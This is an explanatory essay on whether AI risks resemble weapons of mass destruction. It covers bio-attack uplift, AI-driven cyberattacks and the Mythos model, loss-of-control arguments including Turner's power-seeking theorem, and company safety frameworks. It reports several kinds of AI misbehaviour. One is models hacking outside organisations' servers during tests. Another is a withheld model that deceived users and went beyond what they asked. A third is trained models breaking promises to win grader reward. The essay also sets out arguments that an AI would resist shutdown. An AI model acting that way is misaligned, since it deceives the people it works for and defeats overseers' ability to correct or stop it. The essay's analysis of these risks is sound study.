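Every input in the table below is invented. The last column shows the results if AI makes each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed. That figure is based on the pooled estimate in the 2025 trial, which covered single laboratory tasks, not whole attacks.

| Invented case | Attempts a year | Chance of success without AI | Deaths if it succeeds | Expected deaths a year without AI | Extra deaths a year with AI |
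|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical attack on a crowd | 10 | 1 in 50 | 50 | 10 | 4 |
| Deliberate pandemic | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 1,000 | 400 |
| Deliberate pandemic, sceptic's version | 10 | 1 in 10 million | 10 million | 10 | 4 |

In the second case, the chance of a deliberate pandemic in any one year rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1.4 in 10,000. The world would most likely go centuries without an attack either way, so a decade without one would be almost no evidence of whether AI had increased the risk. Yet AI would add 400 expected deaths a year, a hundred times as many as in the chemical case, even though it helped both attackers equally.

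The sceptic's version changes only the chance that an attempt succeeds without AI, and the extra harm falls to four deaths a year. So the disagreement is mostly about that chance, which none of the trials measured. They measured how much AI multiplies success at parts of the work, so someone who accepts every result in this literature could still agree with either the second row or the third.

The multiplication also holds the number of attempts fixed, though AI might encourage more people to try. If attempts doubled as well, the second case would come to 2,800 expected deaths a year instead of 1,400. The calculation leaves out defence too, where AI might speed up the discovery of vaccines.

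It also leaves out the harm that safeguards can do. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, which must have turned away many people doing harmless or useful research. In the second row, a block that prevented all the extra deaths would be worth having unless it delayed medical progress enough to cause 400 deaths a year. In the third row, the threshold would be only four deaths a year.

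## AI-driven cyberattacks and Claude Mythos

AI clearly helps hackers, but no known cyberattack has killed people on anything like the scale of a WMD. To be WMD-like, an AI-driven attack would have to do far more harm than ordinary hackers ever have. The debate over biological weapons is different, because people generally agree that those weapons could do enormous harm but disagree about how much AI helps.

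### Whether code can be a weapon of mass destruction

Officials were comparing cyberattacks to nuclear weapons long before AI was good at hacking. In 2013 General Fang Fenghui, chief of the Chinese general staff, said that if nobody could control internet security, the effects "could be no less than a nuclear bomb". John Kerry told senators the same year that he would call the cyber threat the 21st-century equivalent of nuclear weapons. Cirenza (2016) collected these remarks in *The flawed analogy between nuclear and cyber deterrence* to argue against them. The Pentagon's 2004 term "WMD/E" had also covered cyberattacks, but only because it counted disruption as well as destruction.

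Later supporters of the WMD label would apply it only to code designed to cause mass casualties or destruction, mainly by attacking critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. They borrow examples from the Pentagon's manual on the law of war, in which hackers trigger a meltdown at a nuclear plant, open a dam above a populated area, or crash aircraft by disabling air traffic control. Although the manual uses these examples to illustrate when a cyber operation counts as a use of force, a much lower bar than mass destruction, any of them could kill a lot of people.

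The WMD specialist Al Mauroni has proposed three conditions for calling something a weapon of mass destruction. It must be designed as a weapon, it must be able to kill or injure more than a thousand people at one time and place, and international agreements must treat it as a special category. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, shows that code can meet the first condition. A cyberattack that caused a nuclear meltdown or burst a dam might meet the second. Cyber weapons fail the third because no treaty treats them as a special category. Supporters of the label can reply only that states have begun to discuss rules.

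Supporters also think the label might help deter attacks, since a government could announce that it would respond to any cyberattack with more than a thousand casualties. In 2014, Carus, who had collected the definitions of WMD, and his colleague John Caves found no advantage for the United States in using the label. They thought it might lead to a treaty limiting American cyber weapons before anyone knew how useful those weapons would be.

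A hacker who caused a leak at a chemical plant could in principle do as much harm as a chemical weapon. The accidental leak at Bhopal, India, in 1984 killed several thousand people, about as many as the gas attack on Halabja. Jeffrey Carr, a cybersecurity consultant, objected in 2013 that code can't directly injure or kill people as efficiently as guns or bombs. That is true, but attackers can also kill with machinery that belongs to someone else, as the hijackers of September 2001 did. In 2017 hackers got malware into the safety system that shuts down a Saudi petrochemical plant before something explodes or leaks. They apparently made a mistake that set off a shutdown, and nobody was hurt. It isn't clear what they meant to do next.

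Another reason for doubt comes from the war scholar Thomas Rid, who argued that the more powerful a cyber weapon is, the more narrowly its makers have to fit it to one target (The Register, 2012). Stuxnet spread through more than 100,000 Windows computers on its way to the centrifuges without damaging the computers. NotPetya proved Rid partly wrong in 2017, when Russian military hackers released it through Ukrainian accounting software and it wiped computers at companies around the world. But it destroyed data, not machinery, so his point still seems right for physical damage. Nye (2018) wrote in *Is Cyber the Perfect Weapon?* that cyber weapons seemed "oversold" as a means of physical destruction.

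Fitting an attack to one power station or chemical plant takes a lot of expert work, and few organisations can afford it. Rid's argument suggests that if AI could do that work cheaply, an attacker could prepare attacks on fifty plants instead of one.

### Jack Clark's forecast

In a tweet on 7 August 2022, which Harris and colleagues cited, Jack Clark said he expected malware to become "extremely bad" within one to two years. He expected this to result from a combination of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), models that write code, and the money in ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. He based the timing on how long open-source developers took to copy private models.

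The two years ended in August 2024, and the forecast had not come true. In February 2024 a ransomware attack crippled Change Healthcare, the largest processor of medical claims in the United States, but the criminals didn't need AI to carry it out. They got in with a stolen password on a system that didn't require a second login step. Total ransom payments fell by about a third that year, according to Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency.

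Events since then look much more like what Clark described. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted the "first AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign", in which Chinese hackers used its coding agent, Claude Code. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* called this a major escalation from earlier misuse, when hackers mostly used AI to write malware or better phishing emails.

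The following May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift to "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers. Google had also found criminals with a zero-day exploit, a way to break into software through a flaw its makers don't know about, and believed they had developed it with AI. The criminals planned to use it against many victims at once. Google thought its discovery might have stopped them, according to Security Affairs' *Google warns artificial intelligence is accelerating cyberattacks and zero-day exploits*. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reported that the criminals' own errors probably got in the way too.

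Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives more detail, covering cases from December 2025 to August 2026. A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money for it, broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also collected login tokens for more than 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. A Russian espionage group used agents to check whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, to rebuild it until they couldn't.

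Anthropic picked these as its most notable cases, so they are weak evidence about the typical hacker. The cases involve spying, theft and extortion. Operators who broke into an energy company claimed they could control the current in electric-car chargers in people's homes. Such control might allow physical harm, but the operators seem to have wanted money.

So Clark predicted the trend correctly but expected it a year or two too early. He may have been wrong that criminals would need open copies of private models, since these attackers used Claude itself, in some cases with stolen access keys. But Anthropic can see only the misuse of its own models, so its cases don't show how much hackers use open ones.

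### What Mythos Preview could do

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not make it generally available. Anthropic wrote that in a few weeks it had used the model to find thousands of zero-day flaws, many critical, in every major operating system and web browser.

Finding a flaw is only part of an attack. According to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic was most concerned that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine them into a complete attack. The paper gives this ability as one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

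The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported continued improvement on hacking puzzles and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. The model still couldn't reliably attack well-protected networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

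One of the institute's simulations, Cooling Tower, is directly relevant to the WMD question because its target is an industrial control system. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, and every other model failed all ten. The simulated networks had no defenders, so this is still some way from sabotaging a real plant. But it is a step towards giving attackers easy access to the expertise about physical targets that Rid assumed they would lack.

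Officials were mostly alarmed about the financial system. Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* reports that the US Treasury secretary summoned the leaders of American banks and that British regulators did much the same. Clark told a Semafor conference that Mythos was "not a special model". He said other companies would soon have equally capable models, and that Chinese open-source models would have the same abilities within a year and a half. His last forecast was inaccurate, but if this one is right, anyone will be able to download such a model by about October 2027. According to CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, most assessments suggest that China already has similar models or will have them in slightly less than a year.

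### Project Glasswing and the Epoch AI review

If others were about to catch up, keeping one model off the market could only delay the threat. Anthropic planned to use that time for Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in usage credits so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything as good. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 more organisations.

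A company that calls its own product too dangerous to sell is also advertising it, so it was reasonable to suspect exaggeration. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gathers the public evidence, assesses finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills, and reaches a different answer for each.

Epoch combined about fifteen tests of exploitation into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Some sceptics had said the two models were equally good. Epoch explained that some of them were looking at results for an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and that several tests had become too easy to show a difference.

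A seven-month jump is significant but not enormous. If the trend had continued, an ordinary model would have reached the same level by about November 2026.

Epoch found the practical gain in finding flaws much less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search also rose sharply, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The start-up AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

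The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source tool, gave the most sceptical account. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in their code and raised four false alarms. Their lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools they had already used. But curl is among the most heavily checked software in the world, so there may have been little left to find. The result is weak evidence about neglected software, which runs a good deal of industrial equipment.

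Epoch thought the model's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter. Both save a lot of time for the people who check each report. Epoch also expected that wide access to such abilities would force defenders to fix flaws much faster.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Claude Mythos, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic reported in September that it had found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models, and that the attackers it caught had used its other models. This is encouraging about the safeguards, but it covers less than three months of public use and only the activity Anthropic detected.

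The White House's June 2026 executive order dealt with assessing models' cyber capabilities. Officials can assess how well a model hacks without deciding whether a cyberattack could ever be a WMD.

### Deaths, money and recovery

If attackers used AI to find a critical flaw in software that runs most of the world's websites, and exploited it before anyone could fix it, the likely result would be stolen data, ransom demands and broken websites. That could be extremely expensive, but it's hard to see how it would kill thousands of people.

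The clearest evidence of deaths from cyberattacks comes from hospitals. The health researchers McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021, or roughly 7 to 11 a year. Medicare mostly covers people over 65, so the full number must be somewhat higher. If AI made such attacks a hundred times as common, and each were as deadly as before, they would kill about 700 to 1,100 Medicare patients a year, which is fewer people than the gas attack on Halabja may have killed in one day.

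A long power cut could be worse. The accidental blackout of August 2003, which hit about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, led to about 90 extra deaths in New York City. Texas officially counted 246 deaths from the winter storm of February 2021, when millions lost power in freezing weather. Hackers have done much less harm. In December 2015 they cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for up to six hours, until engineers went out and restored it by hand.

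A grid attack would probably have to cut power for weeks to kill as many people as a nuclear bomb, so the attacker would have to break equipment as well as switch it off. This is possible in principle. American engineers wrecked a diesel generator in a 2007 test by sending it commands, and a large transformer can take more than a year to replace. But an attacker would have to do this at many sites at about the same time. Nobody has shown that AI can do this, and the ten attempts at Cooling Tower are weak evidence either way.

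Cyberattacks come closer to catastrophe in money. These are some of the costliest on record, and none of them depended on modern AI:

| Attack | What happened | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Russian malware aimed at Ukraine wiped computers worldwide | More than $10 billion |
| WannaCry, 2017 | North Korean ransomware spread to about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals | About $4 billion |
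| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Criminals stopped much of the American medical billing system | About $3 billion for the parent company |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Hackers halted the carmaker's production for weeks | £1.9 billion for the British economy |

The NotPetya figure is a White House estimate, and all of these figures are rough. NotPetya cost about $10 billion, which Bostrom and Ćirković gave as an example of damage too small to count as a global catastrophe. Some AI laws set their damage thresholds far lower. In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's of London published a scenario in which hackers black out the north-eastern United States, at a cost of $243 billion to more than $1 trillion. That falls between Bostrom and Ćirković's $10 billion and $10 trillion examples, a range they left vague.

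Much of the damage is also reversible. The shipping company Maersk lost most of its network to NotPetya and reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days, far faster than anyone could rebuild a destroyed city. Stolen data is an exception, since its owners can't make it private again. The Russian group in Anthropic's report took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

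Some WMD attacks are as hard to attribute as cyberattacks, so attribution doesn't separate cyberattacks from WMD as a group, although people often say it does. The United States and Britain took about eight months to publicly blame Russia for the NotPetya cyberattack. The FBI took almost seven years to name a suspect it was confident about in the 2001 anthrax letters, and some scientists still doubt that it got the right man. AI may make cyberattacks harder to attribute, since Anthropic reported that investigators can no longer take a sophisticated attack as a sign of a sophisticated attacker. That matters for deterrence, because a government can't credibly threaten someone it can't identify.

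Cyberattacks seem least like WMDs in how people can defend against them. Once developers fix a software flaw, everyone who installs the fix is protected from attacks that rely on that flaw, and copying the fix costs almost nothing. No comparable fix exists for sarin or a nuclear blast. But getting people to install fixes is difficult. Microsoft had released one for the flaw behind WannaCry two months before the attack. Websites can often update in hours, but the operators of a power station or a chemical plant may have to wait for a planned shutdown, and some of their equipment is too old to get fixes at all. If AI makes a WMD-like cyberattack possible, facilities like these are the most likely targets.

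## Loss of control, a catastrophe without an attacker

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It needs no attacker, whereas someone has to launch a drone swarm, release a virus or break into a power station. It could happen even if the developers are well-meaning, the customers are law-abiding and the system is an ordinary general-purpose assistant.

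Loss of control is the poorest fit for the comparison with WMD, because states can threaten, bargain with or punish the owner of a weapon, but they can't deter an accident. A leak from a reactor or laboratory is a closer comparison, although an AI system, unlike radiation or a virus, could plan ways to evade the people trying to contain it.

Even so, people mention extinction, the extreme case in Gladstone's footnote, more often with this danger than with any other. This is probably partly because attackers usually want to survive and will stop at some point, while an AI system with the wrong goal might not need people at all. The worry is about as old as computing. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a similar warning less than a decade later, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI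 to humanity* (2026).

### The argument in four steps

The usual argument runs like this:

1. Developers build AI systems that pursue goals with little supervision.
2. Some of these systems end up with goals that differ from what people intended.
3. Such a system has a reason to resist correction, since it is less likely to reach its goal if people change it or switch it off.
4. The system is capable enough to succeed.

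The first step has largely happened. "Pursuing a goal" here only means that the system picks actions that lead towards some result and tries another way when one fails, which doesn't require feelings or consciousness. Companies want the AI agents they sell to do this.

The second step depends on how developers train AI. They reward behaviour that looks right, and a system can learn to produce it for the wrong reason. This happened with the game-playing systems in Gladstone's survey, and also with a program for diagnosing pneumonia that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of features of the disease. Engineers can catch that mistake by trying the program on X-rays from other hospitals. They would have much more trouble catching a system that understood its situation well enough to behave as its testers wanted during tests.

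Sceptics have attacked the third step most directly. In 2019 Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people want to survive and dominate because evolution gave them those instincts, and that a machine can be intelligent without them. Proponents reply that a machine doesn't need such instincts to resist being switched off, because staying on is useful for almost any goal. A system whose only goal is to fetch coffee, for example, can't fetch it once someone has switched it off.

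The fourth step connects the argument to the older weapons. In 2025 the RAND Corporation examined how AI might cause extinction, and ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) summarises its findings. RAND judged that AI could not "at present" bring about the use of nuclear weapons, because strict safeguards protect the systems that command them. That could change if governments made AI part of the decision to launch, or if an AI system gained unauthorised access. RAND also described a catastrophe with engineered pathogens, but in that scenario humans still oversaw and carried out the attack.

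The more concrete extinction scenarios mostly involve weapons that have been on the WMD list since 1948. A rogue AI system would take the place of the attacker, so "WMD-like" seems the wrong term for it. Because the weapons are the same, some protections, such as keeping AI out of launch decisions and screening DNA orders, would help whether the attacker was a person or a machine.

Small disagreements about the four steps compound. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets a 41% chance that the whole argument holds, while someone who gives each step 30% gets less than 1%. Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that people would lose control, which they might survive.

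### What Turner's theorem proves

Gladstone cited a theorem in support of the third step. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, wanted to know whether LeCun and the other sceptics were right that people who expect AI to seek power are projecting human instincts onto machines. (They thank Edouard Harris, later one of Gladstone's authors, for his feedback.)

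The agent moves between a finite number of states. A reward function assigns a number to each state, a policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy maximizes the agent's reward.

A small example shows the idea. Suppose an agent can either let its operators switch it off, in which case it stays off for good, or avoid the switch and reach a room with two exits. From the room it can settle permanently in state A or state B. It cares only about its average reward in the long run, so all that matters is where it ends up. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three possible endings:

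| Reward for Off | Reward for A | Reward for B | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Accept the switch |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Accept the switch |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Avoid it |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Avoid it |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Avoid it |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Avoid it |

Being switched off leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the agent choose between two. Avoiding the switch is therefore best in four of the six assignments, even though nobody gave the agent a goal of surviving. If staying on left 99 outcomes to choose from, being off would be best in only one in a hundred assignments of this kind.

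The proof works by swapping rewards. For every assignment that makes Off better than A, swapping their two rewards gives one that makes A better than Off. Off is therefore better than A in at most half of the assignments, and because B is also available, Off is the best option in fewer than half. Turner and colleagues show that the same reasoning holds in any environment with the right kind of symmetry, including many where an agent can be shut down.

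They also give an exact definition of power, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s now, and V* is the most reward the agent can collect from that state onwards. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards, and the average is over many possible reward functions. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the switched-off agent has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single random number. An agent in the room with two exits has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

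The result depends on how much the agent values later rewards. An agent that cared only about its next reward would accept being switched off half the time, because it would compare just one reward for Off with one reward for the room.

Turner and colleagues apply the theorem to the video game Pac-Man, at a point where going one way gets the player killed by a ghost and going the other leaves thousands of possible futures open. Staying alive is better under most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score. They conclude that agents which maximise their average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible".

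### What it doesn't prove about trained models

The theorem counts reward functions, but developers don't choose one at random. They look for the unusual ones that make an agent accept being switched off. Turner and colleagues grant this and reply that such reward functions may be hard to write down, which is plausible but not part of the proof.

The proof also doesn't cover systems like today's. It assumes that the agent sees everything relevant about its surroundings and acts optimally, and neither is true of a language model. "Power" in the theorem means having options, which is very different from having power over people. Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet understand when power-seeking agents would disempower others, and that their results "do not mathematically prove" that superintelligent AI will seek power. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad examines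 this theorem and several related ones and concludes that they are inadequate evidence that AI may soon threaten humanity's existence.

Turner himself later criticized the theorem on more fundamental grounds, because it treats reward as the agent's goal. In real training, reward is a signal that an algorithm uses to adjust the model, and the trained model may pursue something else. Turner now thinks this confusion runs strongly through the 2019 paper, and that studying optimal policies is a misleading way to approach alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. He still considers the paper good within its scope.

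Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced the assumption that agents act optimally with a weaker one, that changing an agent's goal or some other setting can redirect it towards different outcomes. In the example above, most settings would still send such an agent past the off switch, because more outcomes lie in that direction. This applies even to an agent that picks the best of a few randomly generated plans. It also applies to trained agents if certain assumptions about how training works hold, so it only partly closes the gap.

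Turner, whom Gladstone cited in support of the risk of loss of control, has become more optimistic. By September 2024 he no longer felt gloomy about the technical side of alignment, and most of the remaining risk he saw came from misuse.

### Signs in recent models

Whether trained models want reward is partly a question for experiments. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested it on versions of OpenAI's o3 that the company had saved at different points in training. They call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. (The grader is the automated process that scores a model's work.)

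This is difficult to detect, because a model that optimizes for the grader's approval and one that follows its developers' intentions will behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of the same model on invented documents in which the grader and the developers disagreed. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

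A version of the model from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap between the two rates grew from 16 points to 78.

These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the numbers don't describe the model OpenAI released. The trend was also stronger in some tests than in others, and models sometimes recognised the set-up as a test. Still, this is good evidence for the second step of the argument. Højmark and colleagues accept Turner's point that a model can earn high rewards without any concept of reward, but their results show that training can produce a model that attends closely to reward.

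The study supports the third step much less. A model that acts to get high scores could be quite easy to control while someone is grading it, but problems arise when the grader is absent or easily fooled. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model might also do well on safety tests for the wrong reason.

OpenAI withheld a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests of this general kind in September 2026. The model was due in October, and according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the company had planned to use it in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company had confirmed the decision.

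This can be read as OpenAI either keeping control or losing it. The company found the problem and decided to keep the model off the market, but it had also built a deceptive model without meaning to.

The incidents that led companies to pause training earlier in the year were more serious. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up, during a test. Days later, Anthropic reported that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations, and Meta described a similar case in August. ABC News noted that some observers had pointed out that people had turned off some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic tests. So these cases show that AI systems are capable of doing damage, but they don't show that people can't stop them.

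*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the broadest official review, was published in February, before the July incidents. It drew on more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. It treats loss of control as a future risk that current systems lack the abilities to cause. heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* highlighted the review's finding that AI had nevertheless become better at operating autonomously. The July incidents fit that finding well, and a panel writing today would probably state it more strongly.

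### The one-sentence statement

The best-known comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is a one-sentence statement, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced on 30 May. The statement calls for preventing extinction from AI to be "a global priority", and names pandemics and nuclear war as dangers of the same order.

The heads of the three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed the statement, but no leader of Meta did. The Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Martin Hellman also signed, as did the researchers who wrote the standard textbooks on AI and deep learning. Other signatories included professors from Chinese universities, specialists in pandemics and nuclear technology, and a former president of Estonia.

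People often read too much into the sentence. It ranks AI with nuclear war as a priority, but it gives no probability for either and doesn't call AI a weapon. It also doesn't mention loss of control, so someone who feared terrorists with an engineered virus could sign it alongside someone who feared a rogue machine. The press release's headline went further, putting the risk of extinction from AI "on scale with nuclear war".

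A signatory who shared Toby Ord's estimates would think AI about a hundred times more likely than nuclear war to destroy humanity's future. Another might sign while thinking the two equally unlikely. Room for such different views helped to attract so many names, but it also means that readers can't tell from the list how worried the signatories were, or about what.

Pandemics are the better of the two comparisons for loss of control, because most have no attacker and people prepare for them without needing to know whom to blame. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, used both comparisons. He likened the moment to the period before the atomic bomb, when scientists could still discuss what was coming, and recalled that few people had thought about pandemics before Covid-19.

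### How likely experts think it is

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduces both posts.

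Hubinger considers the risk from current models low. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* explained that he worries about superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, which he expects to come from AI systems that improve themselves. He thinks Anthropic, his employer, is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning such a system and isn't clearly on track to get one. Fortune reported that Samuel Marks, who runs another safety team at Anthropic, also wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction.

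This is a very high estimate. Ord also gave AI a one-in-ten chance, but over a century, and his figure included outcomes other than extinction. Hinton said in late 2024 that the chance of extinction within thirty years was 10% to 20%. LeCun has put it below 0.01%, less likely than extinction from an asteroid impact. Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for the same line of research, yet their estimates differ by a factor of at least 1,000.

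Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected to Hubinger giving any number. When the head of alignment science at a leading company says 10%, most people assume the figure is an expert estimate. But nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one.

That is a fair description of the evidence. Hubinger did call it his personal view, but headlines rarely include such qualifications. The objection applies equally to LeCun's figure, though, and companies have to decide whether to train the next model even without a reliable number. It seems better to treat each of these estimates as a report of how worried someone is, and to look at that person's reasons.

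Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the Associated Press that those arguments "just don't really hold water". He said leading labs find them tempting because they help recruit certain kinds of people. ABC News, which carried the story, reported a wider suspicion that companies describe the worst cases to make their work seem important.

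The suspicion is reasonable when applied to companies, but less so when applied to Coxon, who gave up his job, or to scientists such as Bengio, who don't work for such companies. A warning that benefits a company could also be true.

Sceptics have a better point when they say the scenarios are vague. Coxon himself admitted that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" for how AI would end humanity. Anyone can make a rough, debatable estimate of the harm from a drone swarm or a sarin warhead by multiplying a few numbers, but nobody knows which numbers to use for a superintelligent system. Believers often answer that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves will beat them. The analogy works if AI will be that much more capable than everyone trying to stop it, which is the fourth step of the argument and the one in dispute.

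### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

Most of these scenarios are sudden. In a fairly specific one, Amodei warned on 12 September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. People will be able to check that timeframe by September 2027. Taking over the internet is still far from killing everyone, judging by the death tolls of past cyberattacks.

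The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), calls this kind of catastrophe "decisive" and contrasts it with an "accumulative" one, in which AI causes many smaller harms that make one another worse. Disinformation wears down trust, insecure systems fail more often, surveillance weakens political opposition, and economies become less stable. A society could survive any one of these harms, but together they leave it so fragile that a shock it would once have withstood causes permanent collapse.

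Her account includes harms such as disinformation, which fit neither half of Gladstone's label. It also does not require most of the four steps. The harm can occur without any system having a goal of its own or a reason to resist correction, and people might keep full control of every AI system they use while the institutions around them decay.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a different slow route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. If AI does those jobs better and more cheaply, that need shrinks, and people's influence may shrink with it. Replacing staff would be a sensible choice for each employer or ministry, and one that refused could lose to a rival that went ahead.

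One weakness of gradual scenarios is that they leave time to notice the damage and change course, as societies eventually did with leaded petrol and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The damage would also have to become permanent, and it isn't clear at what point that would happen. But those bans came from working governments that had substitutes available, and an accumulative catastrophe would damage the governments first.

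The WMD label is harder to apply to a slow catastrophe than to a sudden one. Al Mauroni's test requires a thousand casualties at one time and place, so it can't be applied to harm that takes thirty years and reaches every country. Testing AI models would also help less. OpenAI could hold back GPT-6.1 Astra because that model behaved badly, but in a gradual catastrophe every model might pass its tests.

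## The limits AI companies set for catastrophic harm

A company that tests its models for dangerous abilities has to decide which abilities matter and what it will do when it finds one. The leading AI companies set this out in safety frameworks, which they write themselves and can revise at will, though some laws now require them to have one. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish similar documents and to set thresholds at which they would consider a risk intolerable.

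### From a harm to a rule

In its framework, a company names a catastrophic harm and describes an ability that would make that harm much more likely. This description is called a capability threshold. The company tests new models for the ability and requires extra safeguards once a model has it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025), for example, sets two thresholds for biological and chemical risk. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningfully more help than the tools of 2021 in making a known biological or chemical agent that could be used for terrorism. OpenAI can then release the model only with strong safeguards against misuse, and must protect it from theft. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or could carry out the whole process of making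 a dangerous agent without human help. OpenAI must then stop developing the model until it has worked out which safeguards would be good enough.

OpenAI compares each model with a fixed 2021 baseline. If it instead used the tools already on the market, each release might appear to add very little, because last year's model could do almost as much. The total help could then grow enormously without any model crossing the threshold. Anthropic uses a similar fixed baseline, the best AI models of 2023, for one of its thresholds.

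OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance which scores count as a warning. It can follow the tests with "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. The company tests versions that rarely refuse and treats the results as a lower limit on what the model can do, since users may find better ways to get help from it. A group of senior staff then uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

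### How much harm counts

OpenAI and Anthropic have defined the harm they want to prevent in quite different ways:

| Document | Harm in question | Extinction | Main risk areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | "Catastrophic risk": hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm to or death of "many individuals" | Included by name, as existential risk | Cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion, model autonomy |
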